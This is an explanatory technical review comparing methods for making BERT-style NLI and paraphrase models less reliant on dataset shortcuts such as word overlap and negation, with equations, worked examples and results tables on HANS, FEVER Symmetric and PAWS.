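The FEVER comparison is weaker than it looks because Utama and colleagues took the known-bias scores from earlier papers but measured all the gains from their own baseline of 63.1%. The 66.2% for PoE comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose baseline was 56.5%, so knowing the artifact gained them almost ten points rather than the three implied by Utama and colleagues' baseline. The baselines probably differ because FEVER Symmetric exists in two versions. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable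 Examples* (2021), Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues tested the same BERT models on both and got 57.7% on version 1 and 64.7% on version 2.

For QQP, Utama and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, separately for each label. Self-debiasing with reweighting raised F1 on the non-paraphrases in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, compared with 51.2 for the known-bias version. It also lowered F1 on the duplicates in QQP from 87.9 to 75.7, while the known-bias version lowered it only to 85.5. Both effects occurred because the bias model had flagged more examples.

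If self-debiasing handles several artifacts at once, it should also help on datasets not built around overlap. Utama and colleagues tested their confidence-regularized MNLI models on four other NLI datasets.

| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | Known overlap bias (%) | Self-debiasing (%) | Self-debiasing, annealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
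| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

Self-debiasing improved accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the model that targets overlap. Most of the average gain comes from SICK, and differences of half a point could easily be noise. Still, the results suggest that targeting one artifact can hurt performance elsewhere, and self-debiasing avoided that here.

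### A smaller network

*Learning from others' mistakes* keeps the full training set and instead limits the size of the bias model. It uses BERT-Tiny (also called TinyBERT), a pre-trained network with two layers and about 4 million parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on the full MNLI training set, it scored 67% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, the same as the overlap rule alone would score on HANS. The researchers then froze BERT-Tiny and trained BERT-base with PoE.

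To find out what BERT-Tiny had learned, they read the 1,000 training examples on which it made its most confident errors. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. For example, it wrongly labeled "Jon didn't say anything" a contradiction of a premise in which Jon "stood in silence". In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. So about 86% of these errors fit two artifacts that researchers had already found by hand. The analysis covered only these errors, which PoE emphasizes, and not the examples that BERT-Tiny confidently gets right, which PoE nearly removes from training.

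PoE raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.8% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 gave 67.9% on HANS and 83.3% on MNLI. PoE alone raised accuracy on FEVER Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0% and lowered it on FEVER by 3.6 points.

The transfer results were more mixed than those of Utama and colleagues. After training on SNLI, PoE raised accuracy on SciTail from 69.7% to 74.1% but lowered it on the GLUE diagnostic set from 55.3% to 49.3%. It even lowered accuracy on the hard part of SNLI, from 81.2% to 78.1%. Adding the ordinary loss raised that figure to 82.0%, which suggests that some of what BERT-Tiny had learned was useful.

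The main model's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the bias model. Among the bias models tested, which had 4 to 41 million parameters, the largest lowered the main model's accuracy on MNLI to 28%, which is below random guessing. A network of that size gets most training examples right, including many that require learning the task itself, so PoE leaves the main model little to learn from except the bias model's few confident errors.

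### Mixed-capacity ensembles

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) initially tried the same method, with a frozen low-capacity network as the bias model. It always worked poorly, sometimes close to random guessing. They think their low-capacity networks were strong enough to learn much more than the artifacts. They instead trained both networks together, so that training could determine which patterns each one learned.

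For MNLI, the larger network is BERT-base and the smaller one is a simple network that matches word vectors between the two sentences. The method multiplies their predictions, as PoE does, with a correction for how common each label is. The total loss is the ordinary loss on this product plus 0.2 times the smaller network's own loss. Either network could learn a simple pattern, but the smaller one should learn it because that also lowers the second loss term. BERT has to learn the complex patterns because the smaller network can't represent them. At test time, Clark and colleagues use BERT alone.

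They also try to make the two networks conditionally independent, meaning that once the label is known, one network's output gives no information about the other's. For each batch, they separately fit a small linear classifier to each network's output to predict the label, then multiply the two predictions. Suppose a cue makes one of two equally common labels 80% likely, and both networks have learned it. Each predicts 0.8, and the normalized product is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. Counting the cue twice makes the ensemble overconfident, which raises its loss, so training tends to remove the cue from one of the networks.

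Over ten runs, this raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on hard MNLI examples, but lowered it by one point on MNLI. Without the independence step, accuracy on HANS and hard MNLI examples was almost the same (64.3% and 77.2%), so the step contributed little on these datasets. It mattered much more in visual question answering, where accuracy on a test set with changed answer frequencies rose from 57.7% to 68.4% with the full method but only to 59.1% without the step.

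A hypothesis-only bias model did better on the hard MNLI examples (79.8%) but reduced accuracy on MNLI to 76.9% and reached only 62.2% on HANS. The mixed-capacity ensemble gives up some of the gain on each artifact to work on both.

### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues train a weak model on the full training set for five epochs and record after each epoch which examples it classifies correctly. An example is forgettable if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They then fine-tune BERT without a debiasing loss, first on the whole training set for three epochs and then on the forgettable examples alone for three more, at a smaller learning rate.

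Their best weak model for MNLI averages the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring word order. It has 64% accuracy and 63,390 forgettable examples, about 16% of the training set. In these examples, the known artifacts don't predict the usual labels. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other examples contain a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. Among the forgettable examples, the shares are 9.9% and 11.5%. Word overlap is normally higher for entailments than for other examples, but among the forgettable examples it is slightly lower.

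The second round of training raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.9 on QQP. On FEVER, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.1% in distribution and from 57.7% to 61.0% on version 1 of the symmetric set. A second round on 63,390 random MNLI examples reached only 63.6% on HANS, so the gain came from the choice of examples rather than the extra training.

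BERT still needs training on the easy examples first. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it only on the forgettable examples, it scored 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% when trained on a random subset of the same size.

The next table compares the methods on MNLI and HANS. Clark and colleagues use a different part of the MNLI development data, with genres that do not occur in the training set.

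| Method | Bias model's MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI, before and after (%) | HANS, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, annealed reweighting (Utama and colleagues) | 61–65 | 84.5 → 82.3 | 61.5 → 69.7 |
| Two-stage, confidence regularization (Utama and colleagues) | 61–65 | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 |
| BERT-Tiny with PoE (*Learning from others' mistakes*) | 67 | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
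| Mixed-capacity ensemble (Clark and colleagues) | not reported | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |
| Forgettable examples (Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues) | 64 | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 |

Using forgettable examples works at least as well as the more complicated methods, allowing for variation between runs. The bias models with a reported accuracy also perform about equally well, even though one was trained on little data, one had few parameters and one ignored word order.

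### When the assumptions fail

If an artifact is too hard for the bias model to learn, the bias model gives no label a high probability on the affected examples. The debiasing loss then stays close to the ordinary one, and the main model can still learn the shortcut. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that artifacts are not guaranteed to be simple, but they expect complex ones to do less harm because the main model is also less likely to learn them. This is plausible for BERT-base, but a larger main model could learn artifacts that a very small bias model misses.

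A bias model can also miss an artifact that is simple but weak. The forgettable examples that helped on HANS did not help on the hard part of MNLI, where the artifacts are in the hypothesis, or on two other collections of difficult NLI examples. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took the forgettable examples from a model given only the hypothesis, accuracy on the hard part rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. They suggest that general weak models capture strong cues such as overlap but miss less informative ones, which still require a purpose-built bias model.

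The opposite problem is that the loss also discounts easy examples that are informative, even if the main model would have solved them properly. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, measured how often this might happen. They took MNLI and FEVER examples that both an ordinary BERT-base and a bias model classify correctly, deleted one token at a time, and recorded how much the score of the correct label changed in each model. They counted an example as one that BERT handles differently if the two models depended on different tokens. They set the threshold using 1,000 examples that two people had judged, and the automatic measure agreed closely with those judgments.

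On MNLI, BERT handled 32% of these examples differently from the bias model, whether that model was BERT-Tiny or a hypothesis-only model. On FEVER, it handled about a third differently from a claim-only model and close to half differently from BERT-Tiny. In one MNLI example, the bias model predicted a contradiction mainly from the word "never", while BERT used both "never worked" in the hypothesis and "worked" in the premise. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data.

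That may overstate the waste because, as they point out, BERT could be relying on a different artifact in some of these cases. The finding also partly supports the assumption, since the two models did use similar tokens on most of the MNLI examples. The overlap was greatest for contradictions and smallest for entailments, at least on FEVER and with the hypothesis-only model on MNLI. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore propose weighting each example by its label as well as by the bias model's confidence.

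Both kinds of failure depend on how strong the bias model is, and there is no reliable way to choose its strength without knowing the artifact. The target of 60–70% accuracy comes from an experiment with an artificial marker. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using out-of-distribution development data, although the same value then worked on all their tasks. They also tried BERT's own third and sixth layers as the low-capacity model for MNLI and got no improvement, possibly because even its lower layers can represent complex patterns.

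## How does end-to-end self-debiasing train both models at once?

In August 2021, Ghaddar and colleagues published a framework whose bias model also uses BERT's third layer. The bias model's confidence determines how much an example counts in the main model's loss, and vice versa, whereas Clark and colleagues multiply the two models' predictions. Ghaddar and colleagues report gains of about 9 to 13 points on HANS, FEVER Symmetric and PAWS.

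In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) call a method "end-to-end" if it keeps updating the weak learner while the main model trains. In end-to-end self-debiasing, the weak learner is a small classifier attached to the main model. It starts untrained, learns from the same batches as the main model, and is not needed after training.

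### A classifier on the third layer

The design assumes that BERT's lower layers mostly encode surface features, such as which words occur, and that higher layers encode meaning. A classifier given only a low layer's output should therefore learn the shortcut but not the full task.

Later evidence partly supports this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, attached a classifier to each layer of BERT and trained on QQP. They counted a pair as biased if its word overlap was above 70% and its label was "duplicate", or its overlap was below 30% and its label was "non-duplicate". Classifiers on the first five layers did only slightly worse than the higher ones on biased pairs, but much worse on anti-biased pairs. A bias model should behave this way, although the test covers only one dataset and one artifact.

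The classifier of Ghaddar and colleagues uses additive attention, a small network that assigns each token a weight. Let $h_i$ be the third-layer vector of token $i$. In its standard form, additive attention computes

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i + d), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

The attention weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to one. The classifier uses them to average the token vectors, then turns the average into label probabilities:

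$$r = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad b = \mathrm{softmax}(U r + u)$$

Training adjusts $W$, $v$, $d$, $U$ and $u$. As before, $b_c$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model, respectively, assign to the correct label.

Because $r$ is an average, each label's score is a weighted average of the tokens' scores. If the classifier gives most of its attention to "not", that token almost entirely determines the prediction. The premise and hypothesis can only be compared in the three layers below, where BERT processes both sentences together and can, for example, match identical words. The bias classifier can therefore learn an overlap shortcut as well as a negation shortcut.

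### Noise on the tokens that the bias classifier uses

The attention weights have a second use. During training, the framework adds random noise to the main model's token representations, with more noise on the tokens to which the bias classifier attends:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + a_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each coordinate of $\epsilon_i$ is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a sentence pair has 20 tokens and the classifier gives "not" a weight of 0.6. The other 19 tokens share the remaining 0.4, averaging about 0.02 each. The noise on "not" is almost 30 times as large as the noise on a typical other token, which encourages the main model to use the rest of the input.

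If the classifier spreads its attention evenly, every token gets a weight of 0.05 and the noise is small everywhere. That could happen with word overlap, which involves many tokens. The noise can't fully hide a word like "not", because by the third layer BERT has passed some information about it to neighboring tokens. The noise also doesn't distinguish a misleading "not" from one that makes the hypothesis false.

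Ghaddar and colleagues do not state the variance $\sigma^2$, which determines how much the noise affects the main model. If $\sigma$ is tiny compared with the values in $h_i$, the noise has little effect. If $\sigma$ is very large, the noise erases the tokens with the most attention.

### Two weights

The framework uses example reweighting, with one change. The main model's weight drops only when the bias model's confidence in the right label passes a threshold. A second weight, which the earlier methods lack, controls what the bias model learns. With thresholds of 0.8 for the bias model and 0.5 for the main model, the two rules are

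$$w_{\text{main}} = \begin{cases} 1-b_c & \text{if } b_c > 0.8 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad w_{\text{bias}} = \begin{cases} p_c & \text{if } p_c < 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the two losses are

$$L_{\text{main}} = -w_{\text{main}} \log p_c, \qquad L_{\text{bias}} = -w_{\text{bias}} \log b_c$$

The main model therefore learns little from examples that are easy for the bias model, and the bias model learns less from examples that are hard for the main model. Three examples show the effect. The first two use the same main-model probability, so they differ only in the bias model's confidence.

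| $b_c$ | $p_c$ | Main weight | Main loss, unweighted → weighted | Bias weight | Bias loss, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.36 → 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| 0.79 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 1 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.4 | 1.20 → 0.48 |

In the first example, the bias classifier gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so the example contributes almost nothing to the main model's training. In the second, the probability is also fairly high but just below the threshold, so the example counts in full. Neither model does well on the third example. The main model trains on it normally, while the bias classifier's loss is reduced to 40% of its usual size.

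The main model's weight drops from 1 to 0.2 as $b_c$ crosses 0.8, so a tiny change in the bias classifier can cut an example near the threshold from full weight in one epoch to a fifth of that in the next. Plain reweighting has no such jump and would give the second example a weight of 0.21. The bias model's weight has a smaller jump, from 0.5 to 1, when $p_c$ reaches 0.5.

The threshold preserves training signal. If the bias classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.6, plain reweighting discards 60% of the example's loss, although the classifier is far from sure. The threshold keeps the full loss. The disadvantage is that it misses weaker artifacts. The phrase "did not" goes with "refutes" in 83% of its occurrences in FEVER, so a well-calibrated classifier given only this phrase would barely trigger the weighting. A phrase that went with one label 75% of the time would leave the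 main model's loss unchanged.

### One training step

A single update of both models works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and run them through BERT's first three layers to get the token vectors $h_i$.
2. Compute the attention weights $a_i$ and the bias classifier's label probabilities $b$.
3. Draw random noise, multiply it by the attention weights and add it to the main model's token representations.
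4. Run the noisy representations through the remaining layers and compute the main model's label probabilities $p$ from the top layer.
5. Look up $b_c$ and $p_c$ for each example and compute $w_{\text{main}}$ and $w_{\text{bias}}$.
6. Multiply each model's loss by its weight, average over the batch, add the two losses and update the parameters.

Step 5 has to treat the weights as fixed numbers because, if gradients could pass through $1-b_c$, training could reduce the main model's loss by making the bias classifier more confident. This would shrink the weight without improving the main model's predictions.

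At inference, the user removes the bias classifier, the noise and both weights, leaving an ordinary BERT-base with its usual classifier on top.

### What keeps the bias model weak

In the two-stage framework, the bias model stays weak because it is trained on only a small sample of the data. In the end-to-end framework, the bias classifier is trained on every example in every epoch, so it could eventually learn the task.

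Ghaddar and colleagues measured this on FEVER. Without its weight, the bias classifier reached 85.7% accuracy, about the same as BERT-base after ordinary fine-tuning (85.6%). At that accuracy, it no longer singles out examples with a shortcut. With the weight, it reached 70.8%, close to the 60–70% that Utama and colleagues aimed for when they selected their bias models.

So a low layer isn't weak enough by itself, at least on FEVER. This may also explain why Clark and colleagues' experiment with the third layer failed, since their method didn't reduce the influence of hard examples on the smaller network.

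The restraint develops during training. At the start, both models give each of three labels a probability of about one third. Every example therefore has a weight of 1 in the main model's loss and about 0.33 in the bias classifier's loss, so both models train almost normally. The main model soon gives the correct labels of easy examples probabilities above 0.5, which gives those examples full weight in the bias classifier's loss, while hard examples keep a low weight. Once the bias classifier's probabilities for the correct labels of the easy examples pass 0.8, the main model's training shifts to the other examples.

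The bias weight also makes the classifier more confident. Suppose there are two labels and an artifact points to the right one in 80% of the examples that contain it. Ordinary training would teach a classifier that sees only the artifact to give that label a probability of 0.80. Now suppose the main model still gives the correct label only 0.2 on the anti-biased examples, so that each has a bias weight of 0.2. The classifier then converges to

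$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.95$$

This is well above the threshold, and the biased examples drop to a weight of 0.05 in the main model's loss. Without the bias weight, the classifier would have stopped at 0.8, where the rule barely applies, if at all.

### How the feedback could go wrong

The same example shows how the framework could overcorrect. Biased examples make up 80% of the cases, but at a weight of 0.05 they contribute only about 0.04 to the main model's training, compared with 0.20 from the anti-biased examples. In the reweighted data, the artifact therefore points to the wrong label about 84% of the time, and the main model could learn the shortcut in reverse. This is a version of the problem that Xiong and colleagues described for overconfident bias models.

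The feedback should eventually counteract this. As the main model improves on the anti-biased examples, their bias weights rise to 1 and the classifier's confidence falls back toward 0.80. But if it falls slightly below 0.80, all the biased examples return at full weight and the main model can learn the shortcut again. Whether training settles or alternates between the two states depends on details such as the learning rate. You couldn't tell which happened from the final accuracy alone.

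Debiasing also starts late in the end-to-end framework. A frozen bias model reduces the weight of biased examples as soon as the main model starts training, but here the main model trains on the biased data as usual until the bias classifier becomes confident. Since BERT can pick up a simple artifact early, the main model may first learn a shortcut and then have to unlearn it.

The constraint on the bias classifier weakens later in training, because a fine-tuned BERT assigns the correct label a probability above 0.5 on most training examples. These include many that it solved without relying on the shortcut, and all of them count fully in the bias classifier's loss. The 70.8% result on FEVER suggests that this did limited harm there, perhaps because the classifier had already learned to rely on the shortcut.

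Incorrectly labeled examples are another risk. Neither model can predict them, so they keep full weight in the main model's loss while correctly labeled easy examples lose weight. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested several other debiasing methods on MNLI after changing 5% of the training labels. Four of them scored 35–38%, while ordinary training scored 41.8%. The lower scores are consistent with this risk, but the figures are odd because ordinary training scored 84.9% with the original labels, and 5% of wrong labels shouldn't normally lower the score by 43 points.

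Korakakis and colleagues also warn, citing Amirkhani and Pilehvar, that a second model can destabilize training if it learns at a different pace from the main one. Here the bias classifier starts from random parameters and the main model from pre-trained ones, so they probably do learn at different paces.

### Does the bias loss change the shared layers?

Ghaddar and colleagues do not make clear whether the bias classifier's loss updates only the classifier or also the three BERT layers below it, and the two versions would behave differently.

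Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models together for known artifacts, but did not let the bias loss update the shared layers. If the end-to-end framework does the same, only the main model's loss changes those layers. As the main model learns less from biased examples, the layers may come to encode the artifact less clearly. The bias classifier would then become less confident on those examples, and their weights would rise again.

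If the bias loss reaches the shared layers, it trains them to make the artifact easy to detect. This helps the bias classifier find biased examples, but the main model's upper layers then build on representations in which the artifact is prominent. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, arguing that the shared layers remain biased even if the final predictions improve. Their own method, READ, still lets the bias loss update the shared layers but gives the two models separate attention.

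Later researchers also describe the framework inconsistently. Wang, Huang and colleagues call it "one-stage PoE" but also mention that it reweights examples. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, list it among the two-stage frameworks. Anyone reimplementing it has to settle the gradient question and the noise variance by experiment.

### Results

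Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with six random seeds. The table compares the average accuracies with their own baseline.

| Training data | ID accuracy (%) | Change | Challenge set | Challenge accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 → 83.2 | −1.3 | HANS | 62.4 → 71.2 | +8.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 → 86.9 | +1.3 | FEVER Symmetric | 55.1 → 63.8 | +8.7 |
| QQP | 91.0 → 90.2 | −0.8 | PAWS | 33.5 → 46.5 | +13.0 |

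All three gains are too large to come from the choice of test examples. Even on PAWS, the smallest set, the 13-point gain means 88 more correct answers out of 677. But a model that always answered "non-paraphrase" would probably still do better on PAWS.

The framework gained about a point more on HANS than annealed two-stage reweighting or training on forgettable examples, but differences this small are not enough to rank methods from separate studies.

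The FEVER result is stronger. Starting from the same baseline, the end-to-end framework gained almost twice as much on FEVER Symmetric as the frozen BERT-Tiny method in *Learning from others' mistakes*. It also improved accuracy on FEVER itself, where the BERT-Tiny method reduced it. Its gain was within about a point of the gain Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues achieved with a claim-only bias model.

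On QQP, the comparison depends on how much in-distribution accuracy one is willing to lose. Wang, Wang and colleagues include the following figures from Ghaddar's study in their comparison.

| Method | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Confidence regularization, known artifact | 89.1 | 40.0 |
| Confidence regularization, two-stage self-debiasing | 89.0 | 43.0 |
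| Reweighting, two-stage self-debiasing | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| End-to-end self-debiasing | 90.2 | 46.5 |

The two-stage reweighting method gained almost 11 points more than the end-to-end framework on PAWS, but it lost 5.8 points on QQP, compared with 0.8 for the end-to-end framework. The threshold probably accounts for part of this difference, since it lets more QQP examples keep their full weight. The end-to-end framework did better than confidence regularization on both datasets.

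### How reliable are the scores?

The reported spread over the six seeds is unusually small, at 0.2 points on HANS. *Guide the Learner* (2023) reran four other debiasing methods and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.8 points on the same test. Lyu and colleagues found a spread of 1.2 points even for ordinary BERT. If the 0.2 is a standard error rather than a standard deviation, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, which is still low. The mutual weighting may make training more stable, but there is no obvious reason why feedback between two changing models would do so.

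Average scores can also change when a method is rerun. In *Guide the Learner*, the joint training method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scored 63.6% on HANS with PoE and 66.1% with debiased focal loss, both about three points lower than in the original paper.

The later comparisons do not provide this check for the end-to-end framework, because both Wang, Wang and colleagues and Wang, Huang and colleagues copied its scores from the original publication. Wang, Wang and colleagues also left some cells of their table empty, including this framework's score on FEVER Symmetric, and explained that the original publications lack the detail needed to reproduce the missing results.

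The end-to-end framework's debiased score of 63.8% on FEVER Symmetric is for version 1 of the dataset, and Wang, Huang and colleagues also list it under that version. Ordinary BERT scored 63.8% in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues too, but on version 2, so comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that the framework had no effect.

The next table therefore lists only changes from each study's own baseline. The frozen weak learners are small BERT models trained on the whole training set, as in *Learning from others' mistakes*.

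| Method | Study | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end self-debiasing | Ghaddar and colleagues | −1.3 | +8.8 | +1.3 | +8.7 |
| Frozen weak learner, reweighting | Lyu and colleagues | −1.6 | +5.0 | −3.6 | +5.0 |
| Frozen weak learner, PoE | Lyu and colleagues | −2.5 | +6.1 | −4.8 | +5.7 |
| Frozen weak learner, confidence regularization | Lyu and colleagues | 0.0 | +3.7 | −1.8 | +3.2 |
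| Frozen weak learner | Korakakis and colleagues | −1.1 | +9.4 | −2.8 | +6.2 |
| InterpoLL | Korakakis and colleagues | −0.3 | +13.2 | −0.6 | +12.8 |

Methods with a frozen weak learner gain 3.7 to 9.4 points on HANS, depending on the loss and the implementation. The end-to-end framework gains 8.8 points, which is within that range, so the HANS results are little evidence that training both models together works better. The FEVER results are stronger evidence, because every method in the table with a frozen weak learner lost accuracy on FEVER and gained less on the symmetric set than the end-to-end framework did.

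InterpoLL (Korakakis et al., 2025) did better than the end-to-end framework on all three challenge sets, scoring 56.9% on PAWS. It also uses a weak model to sort the training examples, but without reducing any example's weight. When the weak model gets an example right, InterpoLL mixes that example's CLS vector with the vector of a same-label example that the weak model gets wrong. The original vector always makes up at least half of the mixture. The main model can therefore keep learning from biased examples while the shortcut in them becomes less reliable.

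### Cost

Ghaddar and colleagues report that their framework adds about 0.5 million parameters, needs one training stage and takes no additional training time.

The parameter count is consistent with the design. Most of the new parameters are in the attention matrix $W$. BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so a square $W$ would have about 590,000 entries. The actual matrix may be somewhat smaller, or the parameter count may be rounded down. Either way, the new parameters add about half a percent to BERT-base's 110 million, and they are removed after training.

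The claim about training time is also plausible. The bias classifier reuses the third-layer vectors that the main model already computes, and it needs very little computation of its own compared with BERT's 12 layers. Drawing the noise and computing the weights add almost none. A careful measurement would probably show a slight slowdown.

How much time end-to-end training saves depends on what it is compared with. In the two-stage framework of Utama and colleagues, training the bias model on its small sample takes almost no time, but the model then has to run once over the rest of the training set. A prediction takes about a third as much computation as a training update on the same example, so this run adds about a third of an epoch. If the main model trains for three epochs, the end-to-end framework saves only about a tenth of the total training time.

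Some other methods add more training time. Korakakis and colleagues measured 4 hours for ordinary training on MNLI, 5 for InterpoLL, 6 each for PoE and the frozen weak learner, and 7 for confidence regularization, which also needs a teacher. They did not time the end-to-end framework, but it would have taken about 4 hours if it adds as little computation as its design suggests.

A single training stage is also simpler to run because researchers don't have to draw a sample, check whether the bias model failed to learn, or store its predictions. But the framework has its own settings to choose: the layer, the two thresholds and the amount of noise. Choosing them by their results on a challenge set would make that set a less independent test. Changing any setting also requires retraining the main model, whereas a two-stage framework lets researchers inspect a bias model that takes little compute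 to train before they train the main one.

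## How else can low-layer representations be used to debias a model?

The end-to-end framework of 2021 uses a low layer to decide how much each example counts. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead add the low layer's vector to the top layer's during training, to reduce the top layer's need to encode what the low layer already supplies. Several other methods published since 2022 also aim to change what a model represents, some without using a low layer.

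### The artifact is at the top too

The idea came from the layer probes on QQP. Low layers did almost as well as high ones on biased pairs but much worse on anti-biased pairs, which were non-duplicates with more than 70% word overlap and duplicates with less than 30%. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer sentence.

Even the classifier on the top layer did worse on the anti-biased pairs than on the biased ones. The training losses show the same difference between layers. Layer 4 and the top layer had similar losses on biased pairs, but layer 4 had a higher loss on anti-biased ones.

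Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that low and high layers both encode the artifact, and that low layers encode fewer of the features the task requires. The scores on biased pairs alone can't establish that both layers encode the artifact, because a classifier that understood both questions would also get those pairs right. The top layer's drop on anti-biased pairs is better evidence, though some of these pairs may be harder, for example because recognizing a paraphrase with few shared words takes some knowledge of synonyms.

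Work on other networks also finds shortcuts outside the lowest layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision models are not confined to a single layer, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traced a shortcut to the middle and late layers of text-generating models.

### Adding layer 4 to the top layer

The method is called DeRC. Let $h^{(4)}$ and $h^{(12)}$ be the CLS vectors at layer 4 and at the top of BERT-base. One classifier reads layer 4 alone, and the main classifier reads the sum of the two vectors:

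$$b = \mathrm{softmax}(U h^{(4)} + u), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h^{(4)} + h^{(12)}) + w\big)$$

The total loss is $-\log b_c - \log q_c$, where $c$ is again the correct label. The first term trains layer 4 to predict the label, which should make it encode the artifact clearly. Wang, Wang and colleagues block the gradient of the second term through the added $h^{(4)}$, so the main classifier can't reshape layer 4 through this connection. At inference, they drop the addition and predict from the top layer alone:

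$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(12)} + w)$$

They argue that $h^{(12)}$ only needs to supply the features that $h^{(4)}$ lacks, because $h^{(4)}$ already supplies the artifact.

The equations allow a more precise version of this argument. Since $W(h^{(4)} + h^{(12)})$ equals $Wh^{(4)} + Wh^{(12)}$, the training prediction is a normalized product:

$$q_k \propto p_k\, r_k, \qquad r = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(4)})$$

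So DeRC is a product of experts, although Wang, Wang and colleagues don't describe it that way. The second expert is layer 4's representation, passed through the main classifier's weights. If both vectors signal "duplicate" because of high overlap, the product counts that cue twice, as in the mixed-capacity ensembles of Clark and colleagues, so training discourages the top layer from encoding it.

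Wang, Wang and colleagues contrast DeRC with methods that down-weight biased examples. DeRC works on features, and it never computes a weight or identifies which examples are biased. But the gradient on the right label's score is $q_c - 1$, as in any product of experts, so an example that layer 4 solves still contributes little to the top layer's training.

The argument also has gaps. The top layer can keep information about overlap in a form that $W$ doesn't use, so a better prediction doesn't prove the representation has lost the artifact. And $W$ doesn't have to extract the artifact from layer 4, since the separate weights $U$ do that. If $Wh^{(4)}$ were nearly the same for every input, DeRC would be ordinary training with an extra classifier attached.

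### What the low layer takes with it

A more obvious objection is that layer 4 also holds useful features, and DeRC discourages the top layer from learning those as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and tested whether restoring the low layer at inference would help:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(\alpha h^{(4)} + (1-\alpha) h^{(12)}) + w\big)$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on MNLI. Including layer 4 slightly improved accuracy on the validation set but greatly reduced it on anti-biased examples, so they kept $\alpha = 0$. The result suggests that $W$ does extract the artifact from layer 4. It also resembles the result in *Mind the Trade-off*, where multiplying the bias model back in restored both the accuracy on MNLI and the poor HANS score. Because $\alpha$ is a single number that scales the whole vector, raising it restores the useful and misleading parts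 of layer 4 together.

They chose layer 4 because the gap between biased and anti-biased pairs should be large, while the lowest layers may miss artifacts that depend on syntax. The choice made little difference, since DeRC worked with every layer from 1 to 7, though slightly less well with layers 1 and 2.

### Results of DeRC

For comparison, Wang, Wang and colleagues built DePoE, which uses the layer-4 classifier's label probabilities in an ordinary PoE loss. All figures are accuracies in percent.

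| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 64.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base, DePoE | 83.6 | 62.6 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 59.2 |
| BERT-base, DeRC | 82.8 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 71.9 | 88.4 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.2 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 66.3 | 91.5 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, DePoE | 84.9 | 75.2 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, DeRC | 86.4 | 78.1 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 89.2 | 60.5 |

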